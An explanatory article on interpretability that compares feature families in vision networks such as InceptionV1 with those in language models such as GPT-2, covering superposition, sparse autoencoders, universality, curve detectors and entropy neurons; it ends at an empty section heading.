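# Features in Vision Models and Language Models Compared

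## What are features, feature families and universality?

A feature is a pattern of activity inside an artificial neural network that responds to a describable property of the input, such as a curve in a photograph or a passage in Arabic script. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text both contain features, which often come in groups of close variants called families. Whether different networks learn the same features is an old question, which took its present form when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that they do. The answer matters for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. If features recur, researchers can apply what they learn from one model to the next, and one could imagine a periodic table of features; otherwise, they need to study each important model separately.

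### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one entry in a layer's output. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A layer with *d* neurons produces a vector of *d* activations for every input. These vectors lie in what *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls activation space.

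In a convolutional network, which processes images, the weights of one neuron form a small filter, say five positions wide and five high. The network applies the same filter at every position of the image or, in later layers, of the maps that earlier filters produced. The output is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers usually count all these positions as one neuron. Counted this way, InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in much of the early work, has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the work. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a filter that detects an upright edge in one corner of a picture also detects it in the opposite corner. The network doesn't share weights across rotations in this way, so a slanting edge needs its own filter.

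A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual design, the transformer, turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and contain the neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

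*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for places such as convolutional and MLP layers, where the architecture makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single coordinates. Functions like ReLU have this effect because they act on one coordinate at a time. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense. Rotating it, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be special.

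### Features as directions

Olah and colleagues treated a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, or a weighted combination of neurons. For example, in a layer of two neurons whose activations may be positive or negative, a feature might be the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is then 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. An input that produces the activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. An input that produces (4, −3) scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, even though it activates the first neuron more, so ranking the two inputs by that neuron alone would put them in the wrong order. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, with the first neuron being (1, 0).

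There is no settled definition of which directions count as features. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has found that humans have not. The paper leans towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but concedes that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem when comparing models, because what networks reliably do is the question in dispute. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects that are now called features, most commonly the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns (discussed below). For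 comparing images with text, it is enough to define a feature as a direction that responds to a describable property of the input, whether or not it coincides with a neuron.

### Feature families

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The standard example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that respond to the same curve at different angles and together cover all orientations.

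Later papers use "family" in different senses. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) sorts neurons into families by the type of thing they respond to, such as position in the text or grammatical form, so neurons in one family may have little else in common. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a hierarchy in which a broad "parent" feature covers a concept that several rarer "child" features share. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a family as neurons that tend to activate together. Curve detectors fit this last definition badly, because when Olah and colleagues rotated an image that made one detector fire, that detector gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next angle took over. A claim that two models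 both have "feature families" is therefore of little use until the reader knows which definition it uses.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

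The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and two neurons. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle (0.87 is √3/2, rounded). Pure green then produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). This vector scores −0.5 along red, 1 along green and −0.5 along blue, and a ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero. The scheme works only when few colours are present at once. Any mixture of at most two can in principle be recovered exactly, but equal amounts of all three cancel to (0, 0), the same as no colour at all.

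Superposition relies on sparsity, meaning that any given input activates only a few of the features. High-dimensional spaces also help. Only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another in *n* dimensions, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Olah and colleagues saw what looks like superposition in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom occupy the same spot in a picture, so later layers can still tell them apart. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small artificial networks also learn superposition in training, but called it very unclear how far this would generalise to real networks. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, which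 rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold features in superposition, the next task is to find their directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list of feature activations **f**, and a decoder turns **f** back into an approximation of **x**:

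$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are matrices of weights and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are biases. Each column of $W_d$ is a vector of length one, and these columns are the feature directions. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss small over a large set *X* of activation vectors:

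$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, so it penalizes every active feature.

Suppose the dictionary consists of the red, green and blue directions from the earlier example, the encoder measures along the same three directions, the biases are zero and λ is 0.1. For the activations (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU leaves **f** = (0, 1, 0). The decoder returns one unit of green, which is exactly the original vector, so the error is zero and the loss is 0.1. **f** = (1, 2, 1) would also reconstruct the vector perfectly, because one unit each of red, green and blue cancel out, but its loss would be 0.4. Because of the penalty, training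 favours "green" over "some red, a lot of green and some blue". This toy encoder is crude, though, because when red and green are both present at full strength, it outputs each at half strength. A real SAE learns encoder weights that differ from the decoder's, partly to avoid confusing similar features.

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors. Others vary the method. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature activations for each input. Researchers disagree about how much the learned directions reflect the model and how much they reflect the method.

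### The universality claim

*Zoom In* made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are pieces of the network small enough to study in detail. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Olah and colleagues called all three deliberately speculative and compared them to the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of low-level features that they had seen in several image networks, and included nothing from language models.

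Claims that features are universal "across models" depend on how much the models differ. The smallest difference is the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared language models that differed only in seed, choosing the most favourable conditions to get a rough bound on what larger changes would leave intact. Bricken and colleagues call agreement between seeds "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". A second grade of the claim covers models with different architectures, and a third covers models with different training data or tasks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) varies task and data separately. It compares 25 networks that share an architecture and a set of images but learned different visual tasks, and then seven that share an architecture and a training objective but learned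 from different web-scale datasets. The most ambitious grade is universality across modalities, the kinds of data that models take in. Comparing an ordinary image classifier with a language model changes the data, the task and usually the architecture at once, so a failure to match cannot be attributed to modality alone.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) observes that findings for and against universality seem contradictory partly because studies differ so much in what they count as equivalent. Two models may share a particular feature, such as a detector for the same curve. They may share only a kind of family. For example, a vision model with detectors for one curve at many angles and a language model with features for one word in many contexts would each have a set of close variants, but no feature in common. Or they may share an overall arrangement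 of concepts, such as placing dogs nearer to wolves than to cars. Researchers call the degree of this agreement representational alignment, and they can measure it without matching features, by comparing which items lie close together in each model.

None of these guarantees the others. Rotating a model's activation space preserves every distance between items, but it may change what individual neurons respond to. Two models might also share a dog-snout detector and little else. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that networks learn similar representations across seeds, architectures, datasets, objectives and even modalities, but this is not by itself evidence that they contain the same features.

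To decide whether two particular features match, most researchers run both models on the same inputs and compute the activation correlation. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. In Gurnee and colleagues' notation, if $\mathbf{v}^i$ lists the activations of feature *i* in one model and $\mathbf{v}^j$ those of feature *j* in the other, then

$$\rho_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{v}^i-\mu_i)(\mathbf{v}^j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

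where μ is a feature's mean activation, σ its standard deviation, and 𝔼 the average over inputs. The value runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale. Activations of (0, 0, 3, 1) on four inputs correlate perfectly with (0, 0, 6, 2), but at −0.67 with (3, 1, 0, 0). In practice the lists are long (Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens), and for each feature in one model researchers look for the feature in the other that correlates with it most.

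The correlation threshold is a convention. Gurnee and colleagues saw no principled way to choose it and used 0.5 after subtracting a baseline for chance matches. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) kept that figure and repeated the analysis with others, such as 0.4 and 0.6. Even features that differ in important ways can correlate highly. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, which would fire on many of the same photographs. The formula also requires shared inputs. Two language models can process the same tokens, and two vision models can process the same pictures, but a text model and an image model have no input in common. To correlate their features, researchers must first supply pairs, such as photographs with their captions, and treat both halves of each pair as representing the same thing.

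## What families of features do convolutional vision networks contain?

Convolutional vision networks contain families of features for edges, colours, textures, curves and object boundaries and, in later layers, for parts of objects such as ears and wheels. The best-documented case is InceptionV1, which was trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. In 2020 Distill published a taxonomy of all 1,056 neurons in its first five layers: conv2d0 (64 neurons), conv2d1 (64), conv2d2 (192), mixed3a (256) and mixed3b (480). The compilers sorted the neurons by hand, looking at the images that made each one fire and at its connections to neurons in earlier and later layers.

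### The first five layers of InceptionV1

In the first layer, 85% of the neurons fall into two families, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*. Gabor filters respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, while colour-contrast detectors respond to one colour next to a roughly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, because a single filter misses edges at some positions that its negative detects.

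The second layer combines these pairs into a family called complex Gabors, which resemble the "complex cells" of animal vision. A complex Gabor responds to an edge at a given angle, more or less regardless of the edge's exact position and which side is dark. Suppose an edge scores 3 on a Gabor filter and therefore −3 on its negative. After the ReLU, the two neurons output 3 and 0. If dark and light swap, they output 0 and 3. A neuron that adds the two outputs gets 3 either way. The second layer also has colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation than those in the first layer, and neurons that respond to coarse patterns.

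Detectors for simple shapes appear in the third layer. About a quarter of its neurons are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one long line than to a set of stripes. The layer also has detectors for tiny curves and corners, a single detector for very small circles, and more texture detectors than earlier layers. A few neurons respond to different textures on the two sides of the patch they cover.

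The fourth layer is much more varied. It contains larger curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors (discussed below), triangle detectors, and small-circle detectors that also serve as crude eye detectors. Black-and-white detectors, another new family, respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors in the previous layer, so any strong colour switches them off. They compute roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

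By the fifth layer there are over a dozen families. Boundary detectors resemble edge detectors, but they combine several cues, including edges and changes of colour and texture, and mostly respond the same way regardless of the direction of the change. Other neurons combine curves to detect circles, spirals and S-shapes. Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a head, and a few neurons already respond to very small heads. Many neurons in this layer are hard to classify. Some of these seem to be partly formed detectors for an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

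### Curve detectors

Ten neurons in the fifth layer detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They became the main test case in a dispute over whether neurons beyond the first layer detect anything describable. Curve detectors fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and single neurons that detect ears or faces, which many doubted existed. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these ten neurons detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out several of the arguments in detail in *Curve Detectors* (2020), mostly on neuron 379.

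Feature visualization provides one argument that a neuron detects curves. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is a curve every time, even when the program is also set to produce varied images. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so the neuron isn't merely responding to something that tends to accompany curves. But the method shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, and the neuron might still fire weakly at something quite different.

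Cammarata and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet to test whether neuron 379 detects curves. The neuron fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, but when the researchers traced the activations back to the previous layer, they found that the curves in the images were responsible. Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way or unrelated images. Images that activated the neuron strongly reliably contained a suitable curve. Weak activations were harder to interpret, because many of those images were labelled "unrelated". The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, so that an activation of 10 in one image out of ten counts as much as an activation of 1,000 in one image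 out of a thousand. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of this weighted total.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, because tracing the activations revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. They may well be right, although accepting this explanation means overruling the human labels based on the neuron's own inputs. The photographs rule out a common second stimulus that strongly excites the neuron, but they are less conclusive about the weak activations, which make up most of its firing.

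Synthetic drawings test curve detectors without the clocks and other content of photographs. A simple arc of the right orientation and curvature can raise a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and the arc's colour and brightness make little difference. The detectors therefore don't depend on particular objects, colours or textures. To check that the neurons don't respond to just any shape at the right angle, Cammarata and colleagues also drew sharp angles and gradually rounded them off. The neurons responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder. Straight edges within a narrow range of orientations caused partial firing, which makes some sense because a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius. The drawings also showed a weakness in the detectors, since barely visible changes in a curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

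The joint tuning of the curve detectors supports treating them as a family. As an image rotates, each detector's response peaks smoothly at its own angle, then falls as the next detector's response rises. Ten unrelated neurons that each happened to respond to some sort of curve would not respond in sequence like this.

The three remaining arguments come from the network's weights. A curve detector receives positive weights from smaller curve detectors in the layer before, and these weights lie along the arc that the neuron detects, so matching pieces of curve along that arc excite it. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. If some other cue also made the neuron fire, there should be a second set of strong weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights. The neuron's outputs go to detectors for circles, spirals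 and three-dimensional curvature, so later layers probably don't use it as a signal for something else. Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following their account of how the learned ones work. The handmade neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations, which they would not have done if the account lacked an essential step.

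Together, the seven arguments leave room only for a second stimulus that is rare or weak. They give less support to the idea that the ten neurons make up the complete family. The range of angles the neurons cover has two large gaps and several smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers and found additional curve features in several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the penalty on active features, the double feature shrank and the single ones grew, which suggests that the neuron holds two curve features in superposition. Gorton presented these results as examples from a very early investigation, not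 as a survey.

It may even be a mistake to count curve detectors. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is a block of several directions instead of one. A single block stayed active for curves at every angle. As a curve turned through the angle θ, the block's contribution to the activations, **m**(θ), traced a closed loop, which one can write (leaving out a constant) as a sum of waves:

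$$\mathbf{m}(\theta)=\sum_{\omega\ge 1}\big(\mathbf{a}_\omega\cos\omega\theta+\mathbf{b}_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The wave with ω = 1 completes one cycle per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variance. The waves with ω = 2 and ω = 3 account for 18% and 12%. The ω = 2 wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, and Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve neurons respond to both. On their account, the ten neurons and Gorton's features are all slices of one feature manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space along which a network represents a continuous quantity. If they are right, the evidence for curve detection still stands, but the number of detectors depends on how finely one divides the manifold.

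### High-low frequency detectors

One might guess that a vision network would have curve detectors, and neuroscientists had already found them in animals. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described a family they had not expected. Fifteen neurons in the fourth layer respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. ("High frequency" means that a pattern changes over short distances.) A typical trigger is an object in focus against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Each neuron responds to the transition at a certain angle, and together the fifteen cover the full circle.

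Feature visualizations, photographs and synthetic patterns all supported this description. The weights also show that high-low frequency detectors draw mainly on two groups of neurons in the third layer, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Schubert and colleagues separated the groups by factorizing the weights, which means approximating a large table of weights by a few recurring patterns. When tested on synthetic textures, each of the two resulting combinations of neurons responded to a range of frequencies and was mostly insensitive to orientation. A high-low frequency detector applies positive weights to the fine-texture group on one side and negative weights on the other, and does the reverse with the coarse-texture group. The detector's sensitivity to orientation therefore comes from the spatial arrangement of these weights.

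The network uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find where objects end. Of the 20 neurons in the fifth layer most strongly connected to them, eight detect boundaries of some sort. A detector for vertical boundaries, for instance, is excited both by high-low frequency detectors with the fine texture on the left and by those with it on the right. High-low frequency detectors also fire at changes of texture within one object, such as the text of a watermark, so they are not themselves boundary detectors.

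Entezari and Bair (2019) had already described "blur-contrast boundary units", which qualifies the claim that nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors. They suggested that the visual cortex might contain these units too. Olah and colleagues reported that some neuroscientists also considered the detectors a candidate for discovery in the brain, and wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

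Neurons similar to high-low frequency detectors have since been found in brains. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* reports on neurons whose receptive field, the area of the image to which a neuron responds, has two parts that specialize in different frequencies. Andreas Tolias of Stanford University, one of the researchers, said that such signals help to separate an object from its background. Both sides of a high-low frequency detector respond to texture in general, but in the biological neurons, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026), only one part does. The other responds only to precisely arranged patterns, such as the mouth and nose of a face.

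### Object parts and dog heads

After the fifth layer, features increasingly correspond to things in the world. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that one neuron in the sixth layer detects tilted circles in three dimensions. It resembles a detector for upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles, and the photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. They acknowledged that distinguishing abstract shapes from objects in this layer is a matter of judgement. Later layers contain detectors for floppy ears and wheels, and a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below.

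InceptionV1 has many neurons for dogs because it was trained on ImageNet to tell about a hundred breeds apart. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these neurons over four layers. For three layers, the network keeps separate neurons for heads that face left and heads that face right, and at each step the two pathways inhibit each other. The pathways then converge on neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases". The complex Gabors in the second layer do much the same on a small scale by adding up the responses to an edge and to its negative.

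The weights show that the network uses the arrangement of parts to recognize heads in any pose, although responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would have been simpler. In the left-facing pathway, a neuron for a head with a neck receives excitation only from heads on the correct side of the neck, and the right-facing pathway mirrors this. Where the pathways merge, the area of excitation extends in a different direction for each, so that left-facing and right-facing snouts can converge on the same point. Eyes, snouts and fur also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes.

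The evidence for such features is usually weaker than for curves. A researcher can draw thousands of curves with known angles and radii, but needs a three-dimensional model to do the same for a dog's head. Researchers therefore rely more on the weights, feature visualization and photographs. Some neurons in later layers are polysemantic, like the cat-and-car neuron described earlier, and don't fit into any family.

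### Are the families real?

The taxonomy describes its families as ad hoc and defined by humans. It includes some that are suspected to be real, but describes many others as categories of convenience or as ones held with little confidence. Some neurons had received months of study and others only a few minutes. The taxonomy leaves open whether the families reflect natural clusters or are just a helpful way of sorting, and whether there is something like a periodic table of low-level visual features.

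AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, provides one sign that at least the broadest division is natural. Its first two layers were split into two branches so that it could train on two processors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how black-and-white Gabor filters formed on one branch and colour detectors on the other, although nobody had sorted them. Automatic methods provide similar evidence for the simplest features. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor, Tripp and colleagues, 2020) presented an unsupervised method that recovered the properties to which groups of neurons in InceptionV1's first two layers are tuned.

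*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) put the taxonomy to a harder test by grouping features in the fifth layer without using the handmade families. Gorton trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict, from the activations for one image, the activations for 32 versions of that image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip). Each learned feature therefore includes a record of how it changes under rotation and reflection. Gorton counted two features as similar if any rotation or flip would make their records similar, and grouped them accordingly. The groups largely matched the handmade families but differed in some details. For example, divots and corners formed a single group that ranged from rounded to angular shapes.

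This supports the taxonomy, but the result is partly built into the method, which treats rotated copies as equivalent from the start and so was bound to favour families whose members differ mainly in angle. When Gorton applied an ordinary sparse autoencoder to the same layer, structure still appeared within families such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less clear. The curve family therefore does not depend on human judgement, but there may be no definite point where one family of shapes ends and the next begins.

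Newer catalogues cover layers beyond the fifth and networks other than convolutional ones. The largest one made by hand, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), describes 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features from all layers of three vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. As in InceptionV1, colours and lines dominate the early layers and objects dominate the later ones, and the second layer of one of the transformers has curve detectors that together cover all angles. Unlike a sliding convolutional filter, one corner detector fires only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches. Other features respond to a location in the picture, regardless of what appears there. The features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and included abstract ones such as vanishing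 points and the narrow space between two objects.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* tests this progression from looks to meaning statistically, using dimensions that an automated procedure extracted from 162 vision models. Human raters judged 3% of the dimensions from early layers to be semantic, meaning that they concern what a thing is rather than how it looks, compared with 19% near the output. The semantic share rises with depth, but most dimensions near the output are still at least partly visual.

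The closest thing to a general catalogue of features so far is a list of filters. Some recent convolutional networks use depthwise filters, each of which slides over the output of a single earlier neuron, and combine the results in a separate step. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on a finding that millions of these filters fall into a few classes, resembling a smooth blob (a Gaussian) and its derivatives, whatever the layer, architecture or training data. Networks performed almost as well when idealized versions replaced the learned filters. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) likewise found the same small set of spatial patterns in every layer after the first, even in a network trained on random labels. Such a network doesn't need to learn the concept of a dog, so the presence of these patterns can't show whether a network has learned about dogs.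 The patterns describe how filters weigh neighbouring positions, whereas a curve detector or a dog-head detector also depends on which earlier features it combines.

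## What families of features do language models contain?

Language models contain families of features for particular words, letters, positions in the text, grammatical forms and topics. They also contain families that are easier to describe by their effect on the output, such as neurons that make a year less likely as the next token. Gurnee and colleagues made a partial taxonomy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which is the closest thing to the taxonomy of InceptionV1. They sorted only the 1% to 5% of neurons that recurred across training runs. Unlike InceptionV1's curve detectors, most of their families are not sets of close variants.

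### What activates GPT-2's neurons

After inspecting many neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each for a yes-or-no property of a token, such as containing a digit. If **v** lists a neuron's activations, **y** marks the tokens that have the property and β is the fraction of tokens that have it, the neuron's score on the test is

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid \mathbf{y}=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid \mathbf{y}=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

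A neuron's score for a property is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the property accounts for. A neuron with activations (0, 0, 4, 4) on four tokens scores 1 if the last two tokens have the property, and 0 if the second and fourth do.

The most common family consists of single-token or "unigram" neurons, which fire when the current token is a particular word or part of a word and rarely otherwise. Most are in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates. A common word like "on" has four tokens, with or without a capital letter and with or without a space before it, and some of the near-duplicates differ in which of these they respond to. The existence of these neurons is a little odd, because the vector that enters the model already identifies the token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons extend this vector with details that don't fit in it. Alphabet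 neurons, a subclass, respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found them for 18 of the 26 letters.

Previous-token neurons respond to the preceding token. One fires if that token contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6 (language-model papers count from layer 0). Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, regardless of which token it is, and are concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the network. Topic neurons respond to a subject or setting. Three respond most to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America respectively, and another fires in medical text. The taxonomy probably misses many topic neurons because topics are hard to turn into automatic tests.

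Several of these families also appear in OPT, a series of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded only whether each neuron fired, and found detectors for single tokens and short sequences in the early layers, as well as position neurons. When a token detector fired, its output removed information about the triggering token from the residual stream. In the larger models, fewer neurons simply marked a range of positions.

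### Neurons defined by their effect

Output features are features best described by what they make the model produce. When a neuron fires, its effect on the output depends on its output weights, a vector **w** that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The product $W_U\mathbf{w}$ therefore shows roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit.

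Gurnee and colleagues found three patterns in these products. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a few related tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a related group instead, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron divides the whole vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network until the last few layers, where suppression neurons take over. This change with depth was nearly the same in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, and in five larger models from another series, Pythia.

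Neurons that lower the predicted probability of a year fire far more often when the next token is a year, which seems self-defeating. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. In their explanation, several neurons with partly independent errors raise and lower the probability, and together they give a better estimate than any one of them would. The evidence about when these neurons fire fits this explanation but does not establish it.

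Some neurons switch off attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and copies information from them in those proportions. Heads often put nearly all the weight on the marker at the start of the text. This marker carries no information about the text, and in the median head of GPT-2 medium its contribution is about 19 times smaller than an average token's. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight there has only 0.05 left for everything else, so its output is small. Removing the positive activation of one neuron in layer 4 from the input of a head in layer 5 made the head attend less to the marker and increased its output.

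### How an entropy neuron works

Entropy neurons change how confident a prediction is while hardly changing which token is most likely. A prediction has high entropy when its probability is spread over many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons while looking for neurons with large weights. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably does something useful. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had very large weights, yet its direct effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron in the model. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

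The neuron writes to a part of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and the matrix shrinks about a dozen directions nearly to zero. Anything written there has little direct effect on the logits. Before the unembedding, however, the stream passes through a final normalization called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

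$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\mathbf{x}-m(\mathbf{x})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x})+\epsilon}}$$

(ε is a tiny constant, and the full version also has learned scales and offsets.) The neuron's contribution increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides the whole vector by a larger number, including the parts that the matrix does read. The logits move closer together but keep their order, so softmax gives more even probabilities.

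Suppose the stream has four dimensions and the matrix uses only the first two. The vector (3, −3, 0, 0) has a standard deviation of 2.12, and LayerNorm turns it into (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). If an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 4, −4), the standard deviation rises to 3.54, and the result is (0.85, −0.85, 1.13, −1.13). The first two entries are now 40% smaller. If the favoured token previously led its only rival by 2.5 logits, it now leads by 1.5, and its probability falls from 92% to 82%.

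To test whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how the model's loss changed, then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a large part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which come from several developers and differ in architecture and training data.

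GPT-2 medium also has a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy. The account is incomplete, because Gurnee and colleagues saw cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation made the prediction more confident. In normal use, entropy neurons seem to act as a hedge. When a passage repeats and the model is about to continue it, they reduce the model's confidence, which limits the loss if the prediction is wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also described token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from a guess based only on token frequencies.

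### Context features and token-in-context features

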